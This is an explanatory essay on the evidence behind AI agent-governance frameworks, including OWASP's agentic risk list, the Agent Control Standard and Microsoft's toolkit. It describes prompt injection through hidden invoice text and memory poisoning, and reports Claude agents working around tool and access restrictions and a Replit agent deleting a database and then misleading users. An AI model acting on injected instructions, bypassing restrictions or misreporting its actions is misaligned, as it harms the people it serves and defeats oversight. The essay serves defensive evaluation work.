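# How agent governance frameworks get adopted before anyone has tested them

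## What an agent-governance framework is and what would count as testing one

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to plan steps and carry them out with software tools, with some independence from the person who set the goal. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle office paperwork, and a few companies let them move money. An agent-governance framework is a published set of risks, controls and responsibilities for organisations to apply to their agents. A control is any measure meant to prevent, limit or reveal harmful agent actions, such as a permission rule, a filter, a log or a manager's approval. Standards bodies, governments, software vendors and researchers publish these frameworks. Companies have been building them into products and compliance programmes, often before anyone has measured whether they reduce harm.

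The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for companies deploying agents, reports that experts have not agreed on a stricter definition of an agent. It does separate two properties that affect how much damage an agent can do. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and the permissions on them. Autonomy is how much the agent decides for itself how to reach the goal. For example, an agent that can only read one folder may be highly autonomous and still fairly harmless.

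### An agent that pays invoices

A company might use an agent to read and pay the invoices that suppliers send by email. The agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account from each invoice, and looks up the matching purchase order. It then calls a payment tool, which is software that sends an instruction to the bank, and records the payment in the ledger.

Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with white text on a white background saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should pay the new account immediately. A language model processes the invoice and its own instructions as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden line as if it came from its owner. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent can also make errors without any fraud, such as paying the same bill twice or misplacing a decimal point.

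The company can act at several points. Before any invoice arrives, it sets permissions so that the agent can, for instance, read purchase orders but not edit the bank details on file. When an invoice comes in, a guardrail (a component that screens an agent's inputs, outputs or actions) can scan it for text that looks like an instruction. This screening usually relies on judgement, often by another model, so it will sometimes be wrong.

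A rule can instead be enforced by separate code that runs before each tool call. When the agent proposes a payment, the code compares the account number with the one on file and the amount with a limit, and blocks the payment if either check fails. Wording in the invoice can't override these checks because the code never reads it. IMDA recommends fixed limits of this sort over written instructions to the agent, especially for higher-risk actions, but they cover only the cases that somebody anticipated.

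Human approval makes the agent wait for a person's consent. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which a company might require approval. The protection then depends on whether the clerk notices a changed account number on the fortieth request of the afternoon. Logging records what the agent did. It doesn't prevent any action by itself, but without a log the company may never learn where the money went.

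Real deployments combine these. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, runs a payroll agent that IMDA presents as a case study. Each month the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that specifies which employee records it may use and caps the total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and records the attempt.

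Some requirements do not suit an automatic check. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes four questions for deciding where a requirement belongs: whether the system can observe the event before or as it happens, whether the rule is precise enough for a machine to decide, whether there is time to intervene, and whether someone can reconstruct the evidence afterwards if enforcement is imperfect. "Pay only accounts on file" does well on all four. "Pay only reasonable invoices" is not precise enough, and a company that codes it as an automatic rule has probably put it in the wrong place.

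### Why companies want controls

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four kinds of misbehavior by its own Claude agents. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in the fetch tool it uses to retrieve web pages.

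Most of this was what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The false tip dates from 18 July, when Anthropic had set a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them nearly twelve weeks later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

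Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the known cases minimal and considered them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though what happened to the Philadelphia tip is consistent with its assessment. The worry for anyone running an invoice agent is that an agent can be persistent even when no fraudster is involved. If it cannot pay a bill because the account number fails a check, it might look for another way to pay. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Anthropic said it was changing its training and that it also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Removing a permission is about the bluntest control available, and also one of the easiest to verify.

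Many companies that use AI have little written governance for it. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) cites a survey of European businesses that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, commissioned from the research firm Strand Partners. More than half of the small, medium and large firms used AI, but only 24% had a documented approach to using it responsibly, and 10% had a data governance strategy. These figures cover AI in general, not agents specifically, and they don't show whether any controls work. AWS also has a commercial interest in the subject.

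AWS separately interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations. Markovic reports that some of those organisations were still applying review procedures designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. A ready-made framework obviously appeals to a manager in that position.

### Frameworks, reference implementations, products and certificates

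The best-known general frameworks predate the current interest in agents. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI. The US standards agency NIST publishes the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Singapore's IMDA has guidance specific to agents, which it revised in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. Among vendors, Microsoft offers its Agent Governance Toolkit. Researchers also publish frameworks, sometimes before reporting any results. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a framework and a benchmark for it, but leaves the findings to a future release.

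A framework of the ISO or NIST type covers what an organisation should govern and document. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) points out that it deliberately leaves open how to implement this. Koch and Wellbrock coded 24 research papers and official documents and likewise concluded that the standards do not settle where in a system to check an approval threshold or how to block an unsafe tool call. If a framework calls for human oversight of high-stakes payments, somebody at the invoice company still has to choose the amount that requires approval, find where in the code to check it, and decide who approves payments when the finance manager is on holiday.

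A reference implementation supplies some of those answers. It is working code that shows how to put a framework or standard into practice, and other developers often copy or install it, default settings included. A product is something a vendor sells and supports, such as a guardrail. A certificate is an outside auditor's statement that an organisation or product meets a standard. Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. For example, well-written code can enforce a rule that nobody has shown to be useful, and an auditor can certify how a company manages its AI without testing whether its payment agent would pay a forged invoice.

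### Conformity evidence and effectiveness evidence

Suppose the invoice company adopts a framework that requires human approval for every payment above €5,000. When an auditor asks for proof, the company produces its written policy, the setting in the payment software, and a log that names an approver for each payment over €5,000 in March. This is conformity evidence, which shows that the control exists and matches the written requirement.

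Effectiveness evidence would show that the approval step reduces wrongful payments against a comparison, such as the agent working alone. The company could slip 100 forged invoices, each for more than €5,000, in among its ordinary ones. Suppose the agent rejects 70 unaided and the approvers stop 5 of the remaining 30. The company could truthfully report that 75 of the 100 forgeries failed, but the approval step stopped only 5 of them. The March log would look just as orderly if the approvers had stopped none. It also wouldn't reveal a fraudster who had learned the approval threshold and billed €4,900.

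Conformity evidence still matters, since a control that nobody switched on cannot work. It becomes a problem when it is used in place of evidence that controls work. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), itself a proposed framework, attributes this to existing metrics, which were made for static models and miss agent failures such as an unsafe sequence of tool calls. It says oversight therefore risks becoming "checklist-driven rather than evidence-based". As late as September 2026, *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) reported finding no empirical test of whether adopting an auditable governance specification improves a capable agent's behaviour.

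### Five grades of evidence

Between a bare assertion and a proven reduction in harm lie several kinds of evidence, which fall roughly into five grades.

The weakest is a coverage mapping, a table that pairs each risk or requirement in a framework with a product feature said to address it. For the invoice agent, one row might put "prompt injection" beside "input filter". The table shows that somebody considered each risk, and an empty cell shows where a feature is missing. But a vendor can fill in the table without running the software, so it isn't evidence that the filter catches anything.

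The next kind of test checks that the code does what its maker says. For example, a programmer submits a payment of €5,001 without approval and checks that the system refuses it. IMDA gives similar advice for OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, recommending that testers attempt disallowed actions before deployment to confirm that the restrictions hold. Such a test is good evidence for a hard limit. If it confirms that the agent has no credential for editing bank details, there is little doubt that the agent can't edit them that way. For a filter that has to judge meaning, a pass shows little more than that the filter runs. No test of this kind can establish that the rule was the right one. A tester who tried only ordinary addresses, for example, would have missed Claude's shortened links.

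The third grade is the maker's own benchmark, a fixed set of cases with a score. Koch and Wellbrock collect several. ShieldAgent, a research guardrail, reports 90.1% recall on its own benchmark, meaning that it caught about nine in ten of the cases it should have caught. ToolSafe reports that checking each step cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average, a result that has the added advantage of being a comparison.

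Recall alone can make a control look better than it is. Suppose the invoice company receives 10,000 invoices a month, of which 10 are forged, and its filter has 90% recall but also flags 2% of honest invoices. It will catch 9 forgeries and hold up about 200 legitimate bills, so more than 95% of the flags the clerk reviews will be false alarms. The control's maker also chooses the test cases. Koch and Wellbrock cite work on agent benchmarks in which small design choices skewed measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) adds that an agent's compliance can shift with the institutional pressure around it. If so, a score from a single occasion is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

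In an independent adaptive test, someone with no stake in the result knows how the control works and adjusts each attempt to it, as a real opponent would. The difference from a fixed benchmark can be large. If a filter stops 90% of forged invoices and a fraudster sends 20 variants, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, if the attempts are independent. A fraudster who learns from each refusal should do better. If the company blocks the sender after three tries, the chance falls to 27%. An adaptive result therefore means little without the number of attempts and an account of what the tester knew. Even a good test shows only what one tester achieved against one version, and a tester's failure does not prove that a more patient attacker would fail. The test also doesn't measure how often real attackers will try.

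Measured results in use come closest to what a buyer wants to know. The company might route a random half of its invoices through the approval step for a year and compare the losses. But serious harm is rare, which makes it hard to measure. If none of 1,000 payments is wrongful, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), which would be 30 wrongful payments a month at 10,000 invoices a month. A result from one company also may not hold at another with different suppliers, or after fraudsters change their methods.

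Once agents are in use, companies tend to measure savings. In IMDA's published case studies, Dayos, an automation company, reports that replacing its IT ticketing system with an agent saved $121,000 a year in licence costs. Cyber Sierra, which automates compliance work, reports that its agent cut a questionnaire task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Neither company gives an error rate with and without its controls. The account of Terminal 3's payroll agent describes the risk of leaking sensitive data from the agent's context as "eliminated by design", but doesn't say how many transfers the hardware has blocked.

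## OWASP's list of agent risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation best known for its top-ten lists of software security risks. In December 2025, its GenAI Security Project published a list for AI agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It is a simple framework of ten risks, with examples of each and the controls OWASP recommends. Within a year, it had become a common reference for companies that sell agent security.

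### How OWASP made the list

More than 100 contributors, including security researchers, practitioners and technology providers, worked on the list for over a year, according to OWASP (2025). An expert board then reviewed it, with members from bodies such as NIST, the European Commission and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, and from companies including Microsoft, AWS, Cisco and Zenity, a start-up that sells security for AI agents. *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by one of the list's leaders (Sotiropoulos, 2026), also includes JPMorgan, Airbus and Britain's financial regulator among those OWASP consulted.

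The contributors started from OWASP's earlier catalogue of agent threats and updated it with incidents, published exploits and expert opinion. Neither the slides nor the launch post gives a formula for ranking the risks. Agent goal hijack might come first because it is the most common risk, the most damaging, or the one that reviewers worried about most.

In their launch post for the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario attached a named incident to six of the ten risks.

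| Risk | What goes wrong | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak, in Microsoft's Copilot |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Amazon Q |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with leaked or inherited credentials | None |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool or component changes the agent's behaviour | An exploit of GitHub's connector for agents |
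| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Planted falsehoods steer later tasks | An attack on Gemini's memory |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents | None |
| 8. Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | None |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing agent leads people to approve harm | None |
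| 10. Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit |

These incidents include one case of actual harm and one demonstration that harm was possible. An agent made by Replit, a coding company, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. In the AutoGPT case, the security firm Positive Security demonstrated that a web page could trick the agent into running an attacker's commands.

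For the other four risks, Sotiropoulos's slides give scenarios with no named victim. In one, an attacker plants a false entry in an assistant's memory. The assistant then tells a finance clerk that a supplier payment has passed its policy checks, and the clerk approves a fraudulent payment. This could clearly happen to the company with the invoice agent. Still, the launch post says of all ten risks that "these are not theoretical risks", a stronger claim than its examples support.

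The post's title also calls the list "The Benchmark for Agentic Security". The list has no test cases or score, so it isn't a benchmark in the usual sense. The post never explains the word, but it also calls the list a "north star" and a "shared language", so OWASP seems to have meant a common point of reference.

### Had anyone tested the recommended controls?

Sotiropoulos's slides recommend narrow tool permissions, sandboxes, approval for individual actions, signed messages between agents, logging and regular attack exercises. They also recommend less familiar measures such as "intent firewalls" and "signed goals". The slides include no estimate of how much any of these measures reduces harm. The launch post and press release don't report any tests of the mitigations either. Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, who sat on the review board, called the list "a thoroughly validated foundation" in the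 press release, but the validation OWASP describes there is expert review.

OWASP planned to test its advice but published it first. Alongside the list, it announced "Mitigation Accelerators", a partnership with the British research group LASR to turn research into working guardrails, and promised "end-to-end validation" with code samples and hackathons.

The lack of test evidence matters less for a narrow permission, which a company can check for itself, than for an intent firewall, whose error rates a buyer would want to know before relying on it. OWASP now also hosts *Agent Security Regression Harness*, an early-stage project that turns known abuse cases into repeatable tests. A company can use it to check whether its own controls still work after it changes models or tools. These tests are useful, but they don't establish that the recommended controls work in general.

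### Adoption

When the list launched, Sotiropoulos and colleagues reported that Microsoft and AWS already referred to OWASP's earlier catalogue of agent threats, and that NVIDIA had drawn heavily on OWASP's threat-modelling guide. Some vendors immediately connected their products to the new list. In OWASP's own press release, a product director at the security company HUMAN recommended its AgenticTrust product for governing agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* presented the company's Prisma AIRS product as a way to apply the guidance.

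By January 2026 OWASP was running an Adoption Challenge, which offered companies recognition and certification for putting the list into practice. Sotiropoulos's slides from that month, which NIST hosts on its website, also set out plans to map the list to Britain's AI security code and to AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. Mappings like these could bring the list into audits and official guidance.

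According to AI Era's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)*, an anonymous online guide, Microsoft published a mapping on 30 March of the ten risks to controls in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Microsoft also claims that its separate Agent Governance Toolkit covers all ten. Claw Times reported that OWASP released a round-up of eight recent incidents on 14 April and sorted each under its lists. By July, FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, had added the list of ten risks to the references in its AI governance framework.

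Most of this is coverage mapping, which shows a buyer what a feature is for but not how often it fails. The mapping still helps a bank and its supplier use the same name for the same problem, and it lets a buyer compare two products row by row. Some guardrail vendors have gone further and tested their own products against the list.

### Checking a list against incidents

OWASP came closest to testing its method with a different list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications. That list covers language models used as components inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that act. For the 2026 edition of the LLM list, published in early August, the project compared the practitioners' vote with a record of what had gone wrong.

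According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 had enough detail to be sorted. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the decision.

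Two risks ranked very differently in the practitioner vote and the incident record. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. Misinformation, false or unsupported output that people or software then act on, came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls this the widest gap in the list. In the final ranking, prompt injection stayed first and misinformation rose from ninth to seventh.

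They agreed on other risks. Both supported keeping sensitive information disclosure second. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs, rose from sixth to third. That finding is directly relevant to agents, and it suggests that practitioners' judgement has some value.

OWASP's leaders defended the weighting by saying that the list is a consensus product and that a single noisy year of data could wrongly override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They thought giving data a quarter of the weight would let it move an entry when perception and evidence differed widely, without letting imperfect data rewrite the list.

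If OWASP averaged ranks using these weights, an entry would have to gain three places in the incident data to make up for losing one in the vote. If misinformation were ninth in the vote and second in the incidents, it would score 7.25, close to where it finished. Prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents, would score no better than 3.5, and any entry that came second in both would beat it. Since prompt injection stayed first, OWASP probably combined more detailed data than ranks, such as vote totals.

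Caution about one year of data is reasonable, but OWASP's explanation gives no reason to choose a 75 to 25 split over, say, 50 to 50. The project could get evidence for a split by keeping the 2026 vote and the 2026 incident ranking separate and checking which better predicts the incidents of 2027.

### Why the counts mislead

OWASP's explanation for the low count of prompt injections is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," as quoted from its report in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect" and concludes that the low numbers mean the defences are working.

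That might be true, but the incident data can't show it, because under this explanation either a high or a low count would support putting prompt injection first. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. That is hard to reconcile with defences keeping incidents down, unless controls outside the model are stopping most attacks. To tell a well-defended risk from a small one, OWASP would need to know how many attempts attackers made and how many succeeded.

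The gap may also have more mundane explanations. A vulnerability database mostly records flaws in identifiable products, often because a researcher looked for one and reported it. If the invoice agent pays a forged bill because of a hidden instruction, there may be no new product flaw to report, and the company has good reason to keep quiet. The company may not even know what happened, whereas a chatbot that gives a customer a false answer in public is much easier to notice. If the company reports only the consequence, such as a data leak, a classifier could file the case under disclosure.

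The counts also don't account for how many systems are in use, so twice as many incidents in one category could mean twice the risk per system or just twice as many systems. Unless someone weights the records by severity, a flaw that nobody exploited counts as much as a million-dollar loss. The 1,075 records that lacked enough detail to classify may also differ from the rest, since a company might disclose little in order to hide an embarrassing incident.

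Even a perfect ranking of risks would not show which controls work best. If the invoice company knew for certain that prompt injection was its largest risk, it would know where to spend money first, but not whether a filter, a payment limit or a second approver would prevent more losses.

ReversingLabs reports that the project's leaders now feel they have evidence for their central recommendation, that developers should assume the model will be fooled and limit the damage it can then do. The incidents support the assumption, and there is a good argument for the limits. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, points out that permissions can be exact even when a model is unpredictable, so a fooled agent might reach one record instead of a whole database. But a collection of failures does not show how much harm those limits prevent, because it would mostly leave out the companies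 whose limits worked.

Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize rejects part of the advice. Maccherone expects companies to respond with more gates and approval steps, and argues that an agent with less freedom is also less able to find and repair its own security gaps. The incident data can't be used to test that objection, but a trial comparing tightly limited agents with freer, self-correcting ones could test it.

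### The Agent Control Standard

With only a list of risks, each developer has to decide where in the software to put the controls. The Agent Control Standard, launched on 27 May 2026, addresses part of that problem. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and technology chief, and Rock Lambros, its director of AI standards, coordinated the work. Other security vendors took part, including Pillar Security, which *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) describes as a founding contributor.

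The Agent Control Standard specifies how an agent platform pauses at set points and requests a decision from a separate program, called a Guardian. In the invoice example, the agent proposes a payment and the platform sends the Guardian the name of the payment tool and its arguments, including the account number and amount. The Guardian then returns one of the five verdicts defined in version 0.1.0: allow, deny, modify, ask a person, or defer. The standard also covers a common log format and a live inventory of the agent's models, tools and data sources.

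This standardises how messages are exchanged, but each company still has to write the rule that decides whether a payment is acceptable. The standard works the same way whether that rule is sensible or useless.

Montenegro (2026), an industry analyst, sees a deeper limit in *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*. A person usually authorises an agent's goal and the agent works out the individual actions, so when the Guardian checks whether anyone authorised a particular action, there may be no record. Montenegro considers the design sound but expects competing standards, and notes that Microsoft released a separate specification with the same initials six days after the launch.

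The launch release for the Agent Control Standard cites no test results. Under the project's roadmap, the first public version would contain definitions and requirements, and later versions would add working implementations. In June, *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (bar-capsule, 2026) proposed code connecting three agent platforms to an example Guardian, with 40 passing tests.

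Lambros reviewed the code and found that its messages did not follow the standard's format. The example Guardian had the same error, so the two programs could exchange messages and the tests passed. On two of the platforms, the code also let an action proceed when it didn't recognise the Guardian's verdict. Lambros warned that "green tests on a security control are worse than no tests" and asked the contributor not to call the code a "reference implementation" until these faults were fixed, because people copy such code without reading the footnotes.

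The contributor fixed the faults and had 207 passing tests by late June. Meanwhile, a run with a live language model had shown that on one platform the Guardian was receiving tool calls without their arguments, so it approved a destructive command that it hadn't received. Open review and realistic testing improved the code. But even the larger set of tests only checks whether the software follows the standard and enforces verdicts. It doesn't measure whether agents with a Guardian cause less harm than agents without one.

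### Sponsors and vendor contributors

On 2 September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the standard as a donation and, in the same release, welcomed four new sponsors: F5 and WitnessAI at the gold tier, and Evoke Security and Mondoo at silver. WitnessAI's chief executive praised the new standard in an accompanying statement. OWASP generally prints people's employers beside their names, so readers can see that Wilson works for the security company Exabeam and that Keren Katz, who co-led the agentic list, works for Tenable.

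Zenity's repeated involvement is harder to notice. Bargury reviewed the agentic list, and Zenity's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* says that another Zenity employee was a core contributor and led one of its entries. Zenity also reports that Bargury co-leads OWASP's project for scoring AI vulnerabilities. Cyber Security News names Lambros as a leader of the 2026 language-model list, alongside Wilson.

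The advice may still be right. Security vendors see many attacks, and a list written without them would probably be worse. But they also profit when buyers accept that agents need the kind of control they sell, so tests by people without that financial interest would help.

OWASP discloses the least about the standard itself. The September announcement mentions the donation but doesn't name the donor, and it identifies Bargury as Zenity's co-founder but not as the standard's co-creator. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, the project's page for the standard, doesn't mention Zenity. A buyer who started there would have to find the May launch release to learn that a vendor's staff had coordinated the work.

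## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

On 2 April 2026, Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that checks an agent's actions against written rules before the agent takes them. Microsoft described it as the first toolkit to address all ten risks on the list of agent risks OWASP had published four months earlier. Imran Siddique, an engineering manager at Microsoft, created the toolkit and had previously published a similar project called Agent Control Plane.

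### From a proposed payment to a log entry

Suppose the invoice company installs the toolkit. A developer adds two lines of code that wrap the payment tool and name a file of rules. When the model calls the payment tool, the toolkit intercepts the call before it reaches the payment software. The toolkit only intercepts calls to tools that a developer has connected to it.

The policy engine then looks up the rules that apply to the call. Developers can write these in YAML, a plain-text format for settings, or in the policy languages Rego and Cedar. Heil (2026) gives two examples in *Your AI Agents Aren’t Governed. They’re Just Polite*: a rule that denies any command to delete data, and a rule that holds an email until someone on the security team approves it. The invoice company might deny all edits to suppliers' bank details and require approval for payments above €5,000.

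The engine allows the call, denies it or holds it for human approval. It applies the rules in ordinary code, without using a language model, so the same call under the same rules gets the same decision every time. Microsoft calls this deterministic enforcement. If the engine hits an error while evaluating a rule, it denies the call. Microsoft says a decision takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, but expects 5 to 50 milliseconds for each governed exchange between agents on a distributed network.

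Finally, the toolkit logs the attempt and the decision. Each log entry is cryptographically linked to the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain.

The toolkit adds two checks for tools that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It scans each tool's description for hidden instructions before the model reads it, and inspects what the tool sends back. Both checks have to recognise suspicious text, so they can miss some of it, which makes them more like a guardrail than a payment limit.

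The toolkit also gives each agent its own cryptographic identity, so that agents don't share a password, and a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which falls after violations and can recover with good behaviour. Four privilege rings, an idea borrowed from computer processors, limit what an agent may do, and a kill switch can stop it. The launch post contains no evidence that a low score predicts harm. An invoice agent that had paid 500 genuine bills would presumably still have a high score when it received a forged one.

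### How Microsoft mapped the toolkit to OWASP's list

Microsoft made the coverage mapping itself. Its launch post, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, lists the ten risks and matches each to one or more features. For example, it matches tool misuse to sandboxing and a security gateway, and cascading failures to circuit breakers, which cut off a failing service. Microsoft writes that "this alignment was by design", but the post doesn't mention any review of the mapping by OWASP.

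According to the post, the toolkit addresses all ten risks with deterministic enforcement. But the feature listed for goal hijacking is a classifier that estimates an agent's intent, and the one for memory poisoning is a majority vote in a component that compares models. Both could be useful, but they depend on judgement rather than fixed rules.

The entry for goal hijacking has a more serious problem. Microsoft acknowledges in *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, such as a hidden line in an invoice that hijacks the agent. The toolkit may still block the payment that the hijacked agent proposes, which might be all that a company using it needs. It would then limit the damage from goal hijacking, the first risk on OWASP's list, without detecting it.

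Microsoft was more cautious with OWASP's separate list of MCP risks. In an April post for developers, it rated seven of the ten risks as covered and three as partly covered. One of the three was "intent flow subversion", in which hostile instructions change an agent's reasoning mid-task. This closely resembles goal hijacking, which Microsoft rated as covered in the same post.

Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026), a later document dated 14 July, shows how the company makes such mappings. In it, Microsoft assesses its own toolkit against the American framework of that name. The document begins with a disclaimer that it is neither a certification nor an outside audit. Of 19 items, Microsoft rated 12 as fully addressed, seven as partly addressed and none as a gap. The evidence was source code, documentation, speed measurements and policy templates.

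Under these criteria, an item is fully addressed if production-ready code with tests and documentation meets it, and it is a gap only if no code or documentation addresses it. Microsoft gave a partial rating for workforce diversity and expertise based on documents such as its code of conduct and contributor guide. It gave a full rating for policies that align with applicable requirements, using its existing coverage mappings for seven other frameworks as evidence.

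Microsoft also acknowledges in the assessment that it has measured how much the toolkit reduces speed, but not how much it reduces risk or how many incidents it prevents. Three months after the toolkit's release, there was evidence of its conformity but not of its effectiveness.

An early package page, Microsoft's *Unified installer and runtime policy enforcement for the Agent Governance Toolkit*, puts ticks beside the risks on OWASP's list and links to a "full OWASP compliance mapping". The list has no pass mark, so it isn't clear what complying with it would involve.

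### The 9,500 software tests

At launch, Microsoft reported more than 9,500 tests across the toolkit's packages, along with continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it breaks. The tests are good evidence that the code meets its specification, and they help keep old faults from returning. Release notes from Microsoft (2026) list 11 tests added after red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

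All 9,500 tests could pass and the invoice company could still lose money because it forgot to write a rule about bank details. The test count also isn't evidence that the tests check the right things, as the 40 passing tests for the Agent Control Standard showed.

### The red-team benchmark

Microsoft's most quoted evidence comes from a small benchmark that Siddique's earlier project also published. Microsoft's *Benchmark*, the file that documents it, describes 60 prompts in four groups of 15. One group contains openly destructive commands, such as an order to delete a database table. Another contains attempts to override the agent's instructions. In a third, the writer poses as a senior executive or claims an emergency. The last contains legitimate requests, such as reading a file. A good control should stop the 45 prompts in the first three groups and let the other 15 through.

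The benchmark compares a prompt-based baseline with Agent Control Plane. The baseline prompt tells a model never to delete or change data and to refuse dangerous requests politely. Agent Control Plane uses rules that restrict database queries to reading data and file access to one directory. The baseline let through 12 of the 45 prohibited requests (26.67%), while Agent Control Plane let through none. Both allowed all 15 legitimate requests.

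The 26.67% rate could mean 12 of 45 or 16 of 60. Microsoft's post for developers gives the percentage and the 60 prompts but not the number of violations. The benchmark file lists 12 violations and defines the rate as the share of prohibited actions that got through, so the denominator is 45. Siddique's earlier article about the test, *The Agent Control Plane*, gives 50 adversarial prompts and a failure rate of 26.7%. Those numbers can't both come from a single run, since 13 failures out of 50 would be 26% and 14 would be 28%.

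With only 45 prompts, both results are imprecise. If the prompts were a random sample of the attacks an agent might face, 12 failures out of 45 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 41% for the failure rate.

The control could also have missed some attacks in a longer test, even though it stopped all 45 in this one. A control that lets through 6.4% of attacks, or about one in 16, would still stop 45 independent attacks in a row about 5% of the time, because (1 − 0.064)⁴⁵ is about 0.05. This makes 6.4% the usual one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a close approximation, 6.7%. Similarly, a control that wrongly blocks 18% of legitimate requests would have about a 5% chance of allowing all 15.

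### What the benchmark compared

The baseline is a bigger problem than the sample size. According to the benchmark file, it "simulates an LLM with a safety prompt", and both approaches averaged 0.02 milliseconds per request. A call to a real language model usually takes hundreds of milliseconds or more, so the baseline was almost certainly a short program that imitated a model. If so, the 26.67% figure is a result for that program rather than for a real model.

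The file's description of the baseline doesn't fit its result either. The baseline reportedly catches about 80% of the direct commands and only about 30% of the attempts to override instructions. With 15 prompts in each group, it would miss about 3 of the first and 10 or 11 of the second, which is already more than 12. The percentages are approximate, but they allow for few or no misses in the third group, social engineering, which the baseline reportedly missed too.

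If no model took part, the interval of 16% to 41% doesn't measure how often a real one would fail. A current model with a good prompt could fail much less often or much more often. Yet in the post for developers, Microsoft presents 26.67% as the result of "relying on the model to follow rules".

The toolkit's side of the comparison has a different weakness, which is that the same project wrote both the rules and the prompts. The rules permit little besides reading. The legitimate prompts ask to read things, and the direct commands try to change or destroy them. Microsoft hypothesized that the control would block every prohibited action "defined in the Constraint Graph", which is the control's own record of what is allowed. A working engine should therefore score 0% almost by definition, and any other score would have revealed a bug. The result is useful as a software test, but it doesn't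 measure how much harm the toolkit prevents.

A rule can also permit something harmful. The package page for *Agent Control Plane* lists a query for the entire users table as an example of a valid request. The engine allows the query because it only reads data. A fraudster who tricked the agent into making that request would get the company's customer list, and the log would show no violation.

The test used a fixed set of prompts that anyone can download, so it was not adaptive. A tester who knew the rules would look for damage that an agent can do by reading, or for a request that the rules fail to recognise as a deletion, rather than simply try to delete tables.

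This kind of search matters more when the rules are deterministic, because anyone who finds a gap in a fixed rule can exploit it every time, whereas a model that fails on one attempt in 20 does so unpredictably. An average failure rate over 45 prompts can't show whether such a gap exists. A more informative trial would use a real model with and without the toolkit, and have one team write the rules and another attack them.

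### The case for rules in code

The argument for Microsoft's design doesn't depend on this benchmark. Siddique points out that engineers stop a database query from deleting a table by withholding the permission, rather than relying on instructions. Likewise, no wording in a forged invoice can get past the invoice agent's account check, as long as nobody has changed the bank details on file.

Heil reports that the toolkit's documentation cites research in which adaptive attackers succeeded 100% of the time against well-known models. This is better evidence against relying on prompts than Microsoft's own figure. It supports the decision to put the control outside the model, but it doesn't show that the toolkit works.

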